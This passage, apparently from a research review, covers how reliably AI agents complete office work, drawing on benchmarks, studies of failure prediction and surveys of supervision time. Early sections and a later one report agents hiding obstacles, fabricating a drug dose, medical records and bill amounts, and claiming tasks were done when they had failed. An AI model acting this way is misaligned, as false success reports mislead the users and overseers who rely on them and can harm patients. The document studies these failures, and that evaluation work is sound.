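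The logs often show that the agent had the information it left out. In one run, an agent looking for a dose of the drug Xarelto logged "Dose found: None", then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Other agents invented medical records or policy reports, saved them under the requested names and analysed them as if they were real. This is much worse than leaving out a failure, because the user now has a false document as well as a false report.

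GPT-5 often wrote a stand-in file too, but it labelled the contents as synthetic, which Guo and colleagues counted as honest. It admitted the problem in every task where the document did not exist, but failed to mention a broken file-reading tool 62.5% of the time. A model's honesty about one obstacle therefore does not reliably predict its honesty about another.

Guo and colleagues count a run as deceptive if the final report makes the task look successful but the record of the run shows that it failed. Their definition doesn't require anything in the model resembling an intention to mislead, so "deception" is a strong word for some of this behaviour.

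Some requests also demanded a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room for an honest answer. When the researchers dropped that demand, unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2. An office that has agents fill in forms could get some of this benefit by adding a box for "could not find". Explicit instructions not to guess and to report anomalies also reduced unreported failures, from 64–83% to 25–50% across the three models that received them.

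All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and every task was designed to include an obstacle. The percentages therefore measure what those models did when they were stuck, not how often agents mislead people in ordinary work.

An agent can also give a false impression of success when no tool is broken. In *FrontierChallenge*, 849 of the 970 runs failed, and 641 of those (75.5%) ended with a message containing completion language, as did 90.1% of the successful runs. Of the roughly 750 runs that ended with such a message, about 109 (14.5%) had passed, compared with 12.5% of all runs, so users could learn very little from the message about whether the work was complete.

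Many of these messages may be honest mistakes. To pass, a run had to meet every requirement across a set of files and results, so an agent could miss one item without noticing and report the job as done. Among runs that scored below 50 out of 100, a smaller share (61.2%) described the work as complete. The count is also based on the wording of the message, so it could include an agent that called the analysis complete and then listed what was missing.

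Newer models still sometimes fail to report obstacles. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, the new models failed more often than the earlier one to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

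OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' result and suggests that the models had often detected the obstacle and would have reported it if prompted. But other products that use the same models may lack these instructions.

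## Comparisons with human workers on whole jobs

To find out whether a client would pay for an agent's work, researchers give the agent a complete job and compare the result with a professional's work or with the standard a client would apply. Tests of single edits can detect errors such as an overwritten formula, but they don't measure whether a client would pay for the whole workbook.

People who judge a finished job can catch faults that nobody wrote a check for, such as the changed slide dimensions that the DocOps checker missed. They can also accept harmless differences that a strict program would reject. But it is hard to tell from a rejection what went wrong. If a client rejects a report because a total is wrong, the agent may have misread an invoice, received half the data from a tool, or lost a formula when it saved the workbook. An early failure can also keep an agent from reaching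 steps it would have done well.

Even the jobs in these tests are simpler than real employment. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three such tests and found the tasks well defined and relatively self-contained. They conclude that high scores would not mean agents could take over a whole profession.

### Freelance projects and a client's standard

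For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues assembled 240 projects, most of them past work by freelancers on Upwork. Each includes a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The projects range from architecture and video to data analysis, but exclude jobs that require teamwork or conversation with a client.

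An agent receives the brief and the input files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a deliverable could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, though high agreement is less meaningful when nearly all the work is rejected. The best agent, Manus, matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of the projects, and the other five did so on between 0.8% and 2.1%.

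To learn why, the researchers grouped the judges' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations:

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Between 35.7% and 53.3% of the deliverables had a bad file, a missing part or both. Scale AI, which helped create the test, describes the same figures as shares of failed submissions. This distinction barely mattered in 2025, when nearly every submission failed, but it would matter a lot now.

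Many of these failures were obvious, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The method is much weaker at finding failures that are harder to see. Judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each evaluation, too little time to go through the cells of a large workbook, so they could easily have accepted a typed number where a formula belonged. Much of the work was also visual, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary office files.

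### A higher score without a new breakdown

Scores have since risen quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, more than 16 times the best score 13 months earlier.

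Better models only partly explain the July scores. The Center for AI Safety also gave the agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the budget ran out. The Center added the reviewer because agents tend to overrate their own work. A reviewer that opens every file should catch an empty document or a missing video, so the review alone may have reduced the most obvious failures.

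Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 failure analysis on the newer models, but the Center describes one case in detail. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, and anyone who looked only at that picture would have thought the job was done. But the 3D model it delivered was misshapen and had no textures.

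The Center's automated judge also misjudged some of the newer work. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 8.3%. The Center had tuned the judge to match people's overall acceptance rate on earlier models, so the close match on those models was expected. The Center attributes the later errors to the judge's difficulty in operating professional software, which it would need to inspect a 3D model.

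### How people and agents did the same tasks

The final file seldom shows how an agent went wrong, so Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded how the work was done. They hired 48 people through Upwork, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Four agent setups did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the OpenHands harness with each of two models. The researchers recorded the workers' actions and screens, and used a language model to group thousands of clicks and keystrokes into larger steps.

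People and agents shared 83% of their steps, almost always in the same order, but they carried out those steps differently. Agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including slides and logos, whereas people used applications such as Excel and PowerPoint. Someone who builds a slide in PowerPoint sees it take shape and can notice mistakes along the way. People who produced their output through a program stopped to check it more often.

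The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the human workers'. Wang and colleagues say that converting between file formats often caused failures. Agents handled Markdown and HTML, the plain-text formats common in programming, more easily than the .docx and .pptx files that people prefer to receive. This fits with the losses that occur when agents edit native files through a library. The researchers don't say how many failures came from conversion, so their result can't be compared with the 17.6% of freelance deliverables that had file problems.

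An agent that fails a whole job may still be able to do parts of it. Manus failed a data-analysis task because it could not find the right files in a set of folders. In a follow-up, a person fetched the files and Manus completed the analysis correctly. The job took 68.7% less time than when the person worked alone.

Agents were also far cheaper. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. On tasks that both people and agents completed, agents took 88.3% less time. These figures exclude the time someone would spend checking the agent's work. Some of the hired workers used AI themselves, and those who handed it a whole task were 17.7% slower than people who used none, partly because they had to verify and debug the results. That slowdown deserves little weight because it comes from about three people. Only about a quarter of the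 human recordings involved AI, and AI did the whole task in only a quarter of those.

This study used agents that are now old, with OpenHands running GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the size of the gap is out of date. However, agents still had trouble with files in the 2026 tests.

### Missing files and broken Office structure

Most newer tests grade agents against written requirements instead of a person's attempt at the same job. *EVOCOWORK* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 240 office tasks adapted from public sources. Presentations, documents and spreadsheets have 60 tasks each, and the other 60 are "cross-office" tasks, which require nearly six files on average. For instance, a workbook, a report and a presentation may have to contain consistent information.

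The best combination, the GLM 5.3 model in Claude Code, scored 42.25 out of 100 overall and 30.62 on the cross-office tasks. These are average scores with partial credit, so they do not mean that it completed 42% of the tasks. The researchers also counted the tasks in which the agent left out a required file:

| Harness | Anthropic's Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11.7% | 11.7% |
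| OpenHands | 10.4% | 56.3% |
| OpenCode | 17.1% | 55.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 24.2% | 25.0% |

OpenHands had both the lowest rate and the highest, so missing files are not simply a weakness of one model or one harness.

Wrong facts and calculations were the most common fault in the delivered files, affecting between 15.4% and 55.8% of tasks. Invalid native structure, such as a table that nobody can edit, affected 5.0% to 22.1%. The lowest rates both come from GLM 5.3 in OpenCode, which left out files in more than half of its tasks and so had fewer files in which the checker could find faults.

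Unrequested changes to protected content affected at most 5.8% of tasks. Many of these jobs create new files, which have no existing content to damage, so this figure is not directly comparable with the worse results of OfficeEditBench. The checkers also have faults. When the researchers submitted nothing, the spreadsheet checkers gave the expected score of zero on only 45% of tasks, and some of the others gave credit for work that did not exist.

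### Updates that never reach the calendar

Some jobs change the state of an application as well as producing a file. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 40 such tasks with real calendar, email, notes and reminder applications. A program inspects the final state of each application. Eleven models did the tasks in OpenClaw, a personal-assistant harness. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 77.1 out of 100, and MiniMax-M2.7 had the lowest, 47.5.

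Of the runs that did not pass, 95.4% had a missing, incomplete or misdirected update to an application, 75.0% had invalid formats, such as wrong file names or missing fields, and 69.7% involved errors of judgement, such as trusting the wrong source or confusing time zones. These categories overlap heavily. For example, an agent that overlooks a deadline in an email will also fail to put it in the calendar. The first figure therefore does not mean that faulty connections caused 95.4% of the failures.

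In a side experiment, Liang and colleagues had agents describe the updates in text instead of making them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose from 59.8 to 66.7, and Qwen3.5-Plus's from 59.7 to 64.6. The scores should have risen much more if writing to the applications had been the main difficulty. Both models still lost about a third of the points, presumably because they often had the wrong information.

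As the researchers emphasise, tests based on text overrate agents. A difference of a few points in a score can conceal a serious failure, such as someone missing a meeting because it never reached the calendar. However, the researchers made the tasks deliberately difficult, with conflicting sources and irrelevant records, and switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could. The percentages are therefore probably higher than they would be for simple requests.

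### Finishing the document despite an error

In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, an agent failed to extract the amounts from scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and entered them in an Excel file. Another agent had trouble with the company reports the user supplied and searched for reports online instead. The researchers suspect that some training encourages this behaviour by rewarding a model for producing an output, regardless of how it did so.

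Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-R²*, show that training can also reduce the behaviour. They took a small model, Qwen3-4B, and built about 4,000 office tasks around real files from the web. The model first learned to imitate successful runs by a stronger model, Opus 4.5. It then practised on further tasks and received rewards based on detailed criteria for the finished work, with no reward if it delivered nothing. The researchers tested it on GDPval, OpenAI's set of 220 tasks from professional work:

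| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the deliverable despite an unfixed error | 55.0% | 16.0% | 11.0% |
| Checked the deliverable again | 0.5% | 91.7% | 95.8% |
| Left placeholder text in it | 12.5% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| GDPval score | 32.4% | 45.3% | 51.0% |

The top row covers only cases where the model met an error while building the deliverable. Most of the improvement came from imitation, so the experiment is not strong evidence that rewards were the original problem. The model ended up leaving placeholder text at the same rate as the experts, and it is unusual for a small agent to match people on a measure of care.

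Tool errors rose from 2.9 to 12.9 per task as the work improved. The untrained model tended to give up on a difficult file and write the report anyway, while the trained one kept trying and so ran into more errors. A harness that stopped an agent after a fixed number of errors could therefore make its work worse.

Rechecking a document does not guarantee that its contents are right. Even after training the model, Pan and colleagues could trace only 38.8% of the numbers in an average deliverable to a source. Larger models may behave quite differently from one this small, although Gemini 2.5 Pro made a similar mistake in one example, when it turned key measurements from a materials test into empty values without comment and then produced a report with blank charts.

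### File errors as a share of all failures

The rise in the Remote Labor Index does not show whether file errors now account for a smaller share of failures. Fable 5.2 failed 58.7% of the projects. If 17.6% of its deliverables still had unusable files, and all of those failed, they would account for 30% of its failures, up from about 18% in 2025. If the share had stayed at 18%, about 11% of its deliverables would have unusable files. The score of 41.3% is consistent with either rate, and with a much lower one.

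*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, comparing strong and cheap systems on the same work. Its 77 tasks include comparing products, planning trips and preparing research summaries from live websites. To pass, an agent must score at least 85% overall and at least 3 out of 5 on every part of the job. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 tied for first among 23 combinations of model and harness, each passing 54.55% of the tasks.

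The researchers then looked at every part that lost points in four high-scoring systems and six low-cost ones. Another model sorted the reasons for the lost points, and its labels had matched people's on 92 of 100 examples.

| Measure | High-scoring systems | Low-cost systems |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with no valid output file | 0.3% | 7.1% |
| Parts that lost points over format, per 100 | 1.1 | 8.2 |
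| Parts that lost points for any reason, per 100 | 57 | 76 |

Missing or badly formatted files account for about 11% of the deductions among the cheap systems and 2% among the strong ones. The gap between the two groups is therefore proportionally larger for file errors than for other errors.

The strong systems lost more of their points over the content of their files. They were more likely than the cheap ones to add details that the cited web page did not support. They also left out useful information they had found. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol found that US wage figures for software developers also cover testers, but did not mention this in the table or summary it delivered.

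This comparison probably understates obvious failures. Huang and colleagues repeated any run that crashed or timed out until they had a clean one, which an office worker with a deadline might not have time to do. The test also used its own format rules, so a file could satisfy them and still contain a damaged formula. The systems differ in price and harness as well as ability, so the gap between them does not measure progress over time.

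Liu and colleagues used two automated methods to revise the mini-SWE-agent harness, keeping the model, GLM 5.3, constant. The share of tasks with a missing file fell from 26.7% to 21.7% with one method and 18.3% with the other. Wrong facts and calculations rose from 50.8% of tasks to 54.2% and 55.8%, and invalid native structure rose from 10.8% to 12.5% and 15.8%. The researchers attribute part of the increase to the extra files, which gave the checkers more to examine. The second method also added a check for completed work, which crashed in 31 of 120 attempts.

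Missing and unusable files have therefore probably declined as a share of the strongest systems' failures, by more than the general rise in quality would explain. None of these tests has tracked quiet errors, such as a total that doesn't update or an email that was never sent, from one generation of models to the next. Their share of failures may be growing, since most of Opus 5's failures in the Word tests were valid documents with errors in them.

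## Studies of whether failures can be predicted

If people could tell in advance which tasks an agent would get wrong, they could do those themselves and check the rest lightly. They can base a prediction on the agent's past results, its own estimate of whether it will succeed, or a general sense of what AI does well. Researchers have tested all three, with mostly discouraging results.

### Five successes in a row

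A company that has an agent update the same workbook every month needs every update to succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks in a test. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programmers, who can often test several attempts and keep one that works.

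If attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance of k successes in a row is p<sup>k</sup>. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would succeed five times in a row 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>). Because p is unknown, Yao and colleagues run each task n times, count the c successes and estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k runs that contain no failure.

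Multiplying the average in this way can be too pessimistic, because tasks differ. If an agent always succeeds at nine kinds of task and always fails at a tenth, its average is 90%. Its pass^5 is also 90%, not 59%, because repeating any of the nine succeeds every time. The chance of succeeding at all of five tasks picked at random is still 59%. The τ-bench results show this effect. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, pass^8 would have been 2%.

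Repeated attempts can also fail together because they share a cause. A faulty server can make every run in a week fail, and a library that deletes a workbook's drop-down lists will delete them every time.

### Similar averages, different records

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunding an order or updating an insurance claim. A run passed only if the agent made every required change to the records and no others.

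| Model | Average success | Tasks passed all 20 times | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average success rate, but a single success is much stronger evidence of reliability for Opus 5. If an agent succeeds in one attempt at a randomly chosen task from the test, the chance that it passed that task all 20 times is 71% for Opus 5, 39% for GPT-5.4 and 23% for Kimi K3. Some of the variation between attempts comes from the test itself, because another model played the customer and could word its replies differently each time.

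In other tests, too, agents could do many tasks but did not do them every time. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs but passed only 12 of them every time. In Kraishan's tests, fault-free runs of the same task often ended differently. On the programming tasks of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra, but Astra earned them in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus.

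A user also has to know whether the earlier runs succeeded. Li, Ko and colleagues examined nearly 80,000 failed runs by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had changed at least one record, received no explicit error in its last tool response and ended with a normal closing message. A user who counted those runs as successes would greatly overestimate the agent's reliability.

Success on a small job is also weak evidence about a larger one, as the results of DELEGATE-52 and WordEval showed.

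### Whether reliability has risen with accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured several parts of reliability separately for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance with web pages and files. They ran each task five times.

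The researchers score the consistency of an agent's results on each task as (2p − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. In five runs, five successes or five failures score 1, and four successes score 0.36. They also measure whether the agent uses similar steps and resources each time. Robustness is the share of an agent's accuracy that remains when the researchers reword the request, make tools fail or change data formats. They measure predictability by comparing the agent's stated confidence with its results.

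Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but the combined reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Most models handled tool errors and changed formats well, but rewording the request lowered some models' accuracy, especially on GAIA, so reusing a successful request word for word may be safer than rewording it.

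How well this measures progress depends on how the score works. Robustness to tool errors was already near its maximum, so it could hardly rise. An agent also scores high on consistency if it fails every time. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds 16.7% of the time and has the fifth-highest consistency of results. An agent that goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time has improved, but its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.

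However, consistency has probably improved in the newest models, which Rabanser and colleagues did not test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models much larger compute budgets than usual and found that newer ones generally solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. In the business tasks, Opus 5 passed 241 tasks all 20 times, compared with only 70 for Opus 4.6. The improvement is uneven, since GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 61.9% but passed only 82 tasks every time.

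Seeing an agent follow its usual steps is only limited evidence that it will work correctly. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents mostly repeated the same sequence of tools but varied details such as search terms and date formats. A similarly small detail made the company-search service ignore a filter.

### The agent's own estimate

An agent's stated confidence could be useful if it is well calibrated, so that tasks given 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time. It could also be useful if it discriminates well, with higher confidence for successes than for failures. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

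Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested both on 100 programming tasks. A second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after seeing the result:

| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
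| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished work did not improve the estimates and may have made them worse, although the differences are small enough to be chance. The researchers suggest that the second agent gave higher estimates because the result looked plausible. For one failed repair, it estimated an 85% chance of success when told to review the work, but 25% when told to look for bugs. The lower estimate came after it found that another part of the program would still leave out the missing field. Across all tasks, the instruction to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. With GPT-5.2-Codex, however, it lowered the estimates for good and bad work equally, so the estimates were no more useful for distinguishing between them.

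Agents can also be far too pessimistic. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had five OpenAI models reproduce the results of published research from its code. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but stated an average confidence of 32.1%, and their confidence separated successes from failures no better than guessing. Confidence correlated with the number of command errors the agents had met, which was unrelated to success. Because so few attempts failed, the study is stronger evidence that the agents' confidence was too low overall than that it could not distinguish successes from failures.

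A user therefore cannot rely on an agent's stated confidence as it stands. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recalibrating it against known results. For example, if half the tasks that an agent rated at 80% have succeeded, the user would treat an 80% rating as 50%. Recalibration corrects the level of confidence but does not improve discrimination, which is how well the ratings separate tasks that succeed from tasks that fail. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

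The best results come from web research. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, mostly on questions that required long searches, and asked them for a confidence score at every step. At the final step, the average AUROC was 0.85. Halfway through, no measure of uncertainty exceeded 0.60, and 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their early confidence scores often concerned an approach they later dropped.

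Such a score can help someone decide whether to accept an answer or run the search again, but it is produced too late to help them decide whether to delegate the task. It may also not work for office files. An agent doing research can check a candidate answer against the clues in the question, but an agent that has overwritten a formula may have nothing in its context that conflicts with its result.

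Training can improve the estimates somewhat. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded small models in text-based games for stating confidence that matched the outcome. The models learned to recognise earlier which tasks they would fail, but mostly did not learn to tell which attempts at the same task would fail. That would help a manager choose which tasks to delegate, but not find the one bad update in a year of monthly updates.

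### What people expect of AI

People usually judge an agent as they would a colleague, by generalising from what they have seen it do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of such generalisations across 79 question-answering tasks. A program could learn to predict how people generalised, but the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. When the stakes were high, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, presumably because its successes led people to trust it with questions it could not answer.

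*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) supports this with a different kind of prediction. Participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI's. It also describes a 2024 experiment in which people could predict someone's performance on one task from their performance on another, but did poorly at predicting a language model's. People could easily make the same mistake with office files. A colleague who can trace a wrong figure through a workbook, a chart and a slide is unlikely to unhide a worksheet by accident, but Codex did both in OfficeEditBench.

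*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known field experiment, in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked either with GPT-4 or without AI. On product-development work, the consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality. The researchers designed another task, which required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes, so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. On that task, 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4.

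Many of these professionals evidently did not recognise that the AI would mislead them on this task. The experiment cannot show how often such tasks come up, because the researchers chose this one for its difficulty. The journal published the study in March 2026, but the working paper appeared in September 2023, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). The consultants used a chatbot, and current agents would probably fail on different tasks. People have also had three years since the experiment to learn where AI goes wrong, which may have improved their judgement.

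### What a trial on one's own files can show

Office files make prediction even harder. Two workbooks can look the same to a person although only one contains a hidden sheet or a drop-down list, so success with one is poor evidence about the other. The agent may also miss the difference if its library never loads the feature it is about to lose, and its confidence will then not reflect the risk.

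Software changes can make an old record misleading. While auditing their harness for GAIA, the Princeton researchers found that the agent had failed every task with an .xlsx file because of a missing import, a line that loads code. The failures were consistent but had nothing to do with the model, and adding the import could end them. An update can also cause new failures, as when a new version of Office stopped Copilot from reading workbooks.

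Success rates also don't measure how serious an error is. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. A wrong font and an exposed salary sheet each count as one failure, and experience with the first does little to help predict the second.

A trial on copies of one's own files avoids some of these problems, because it uses the right files, the installed software and the usual requests. But a clean result is weaker evidence than most people would expect. An agent with a true failure rate of 10% would still have a 4% chance of making 30 independent edits without a failure (0.9<sup>30</sup>). Under the statistical rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n trials without a failure, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p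 ≈ 3/n when n is large. The upper limit is therefore about 10% after 30 clean trials and about 1% after 300.

Nadgir and colleagues' best agent passed all 39 tasks, and the 95% interval they report for its success rate still runs from 91% to 100%. (The rule of three would put the lower end at about 92%, because it is a one-sided limit.)

The trials must also be independent and resemble the future work. Thirty edits to one workbook mainly show how well the agent handles that workbook. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the variation in one agent's results, and differences between runs of the same task accounted for the rest. With those figures, running 30 different tasks once each would estimate the agent's success rate with a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with about 22 points for running three tasks ten times each.

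A trial is much better at finding faults that happen every time than faults that happen occasionally. If a library always removes drop-down lists, one edit to a workbook that contains them will reveal the fault, provided that someone compares the lists before and after. A fault that affects one edit in 200 has an 86% chance of not appearing in 30 edits. Anyone who keeps the test files can repeat the trial after an update to the model, the harness or Office.

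## Surveys and work records of the time spent supervising

People cannot reliably predict which tasks an agent will get wrong, so someone has to check its work. Most estimates of how long this takes come from surveys, which usually cover AI in general and so mix agents with chatbots. The best records of actual work come from software companies.

### Eleven hours saved, 6.4 hours supervising

Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *The Work AI Index 2026*, surveyed 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer. Half were in the United States and a quarter each in Britain and Australia, and they answered between December 2025 and January 2026. They estimated that AI automation saved them about 11 hours a week. They also reported spending 6.4 hours a week making AI usable, which the researchers call "botsitting":

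| Activity | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Supplying context, such as which file is current | 2.3 |
| Checking output | 2.2 |
| Working out what went wrong and trying again | 1.7 |
| Other, such as cleaning up and switching between tools | 0.2 |

Strictly speaking, only the 2.2 hours of checking are time spent on review. Supplying context is more like briefing a colleague, which takes time whoever does the job.

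Glean, which published the survey, sells an AI platform that connects to a company's data. Its press release, *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), attributes the reduced gains to a lack of context, which the platform is meant to supply. This commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and researchers from several universities are among the authors. But more than a third of the total comes from counting context as supervision.

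The sample also leans towards people who use AI a lot. Hinds and colleagues matched it to national populations by age, gender and income, but 2,028 of the 6,000 respondents worked in IT. The researchers acknowledge the skew and report that their main findings hold after adjusting for role, industry and intensity of use.

More supervision may be a good sign. Workers who credited AI with improving both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on supervision, compared with 33% for those who gained least.

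### Why 11 minus 6.4 is not a safe calculation

Subtracting one number from the other does not establish that AI saves a net 4.6 hours a week, though Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* encourages that reading by saying that more than half the saved time "comes back in another form". UC Today's *Report Finds AI Is Saving Workers 12 Hours a Week* (2026) treats the British figures the same way, counting 6.3 of the 12 hours saved as lost.

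Subtracting supervision time from the hours respondents say they saved gives the net saving only if they haven't already subtracted it. Suppose an analyst's monthly report used to take five hours, and with an agent it takes half an hour of briefing and an hour of checking. If the analyst reports a saving of five hours, subtracting the 1.5 hours of supervision correctly gives 3.5. But many people would report a saving of 3.5 hours in the first place, and subtracting the supervision again would wrongly give two.

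The 11 hours might also have come from a different question, which asked how much of their output AI automates. Respondents estimated 27%, which is 10.8 hours of a 40-hour week. If Glean calculated the saving this way, it represents work that people no longer do by hand, without subtracting the time they spend with AI. Hinds and colleagues report that 6.4 hours is 37% of that time, which implies a total of about 17 hours a week, including 6.2 hours of producing work with AI and 4.7 hours of learning tools and building agents.

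| What respondents had already deducted from the 11 hours | Remaining saving per week |
|---|---|
| All their time with AI | 11.0 hours |
| Everything except supervision | 4.6 hours |
| Neither supervision nor producing work with AI | −1.6 hours |

The negative figure is probably too pessimistic, because people also use AI for work they don't consider automated. But the survey's headline numbers are consistent with a large saving, a modest one or none.

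According to a post on bubbles.town, Hinds suggested in an interview with the Financial Times that the estimate of 11 hours saved is too high, because workers had not counted all the time they spent waiting for agents and often ignored the time lost switching between tools. If they left out only some of this time, they had presumably deducted the rest already, and subtracting the full 6.4 hours would count that part twice. The introduction to a podcast with Hinds, The Cognitive Revolution's *Babysitting the Machine*, gives the time saved as 13 hours instead of 11.

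The Work AI Index would not support the headline of an October article on the technology site TechRadar, *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work* (Cawley, 2026). The nearest result in the index is that workers spend 37% of their AI time on supervision and 36% on producing work with AI. That comparison leaves out all the work they do without AI, and 6.4 hours is only about a sixth of a 40-hour week.

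### Other surveys of correcting and redoing work

Workday, which sells personnel software, surveyed 3,200 employees and managers around the world in November 2025. According to Axios' *Sure, AI is speeding up work — it's also creating more* (2026), 85% said AI saved them between one and seven hours a week, but correcting, rewriting and verifying its output took up about 37% of the time saved. Glean's figure is also 37%, but it is a share of the time people spend with AI.

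Workday also estimates far fewer hours than Glean. HCAMag's *AI productivity gains offset by rework costs, study finds* reports that highly engaged users spend about 1.5 weeks a year, or roughly 60 hours, fixing output. Glean's 6.4 hours a week would come to about 307 hours over 48 working weeks, five times as much. Even without the context and "other" categories, Glean's total would be about three times Workday's.

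Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed more than 1,100 people who use AI at large US companies. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week fixing* (2026) reports that 58% spent at least three hours a week revising or redoing AI output, and 35% spent at least five. ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’* reports that employees without AI training spent less time on this, but only 69% of them said that AI made them more productive, compared with 94% of trained employees. The untrained employees may have used AI less or checked it less, so a company that tried only to reduce correction time could end up with less useful work or more missed errors.

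### What light editing means

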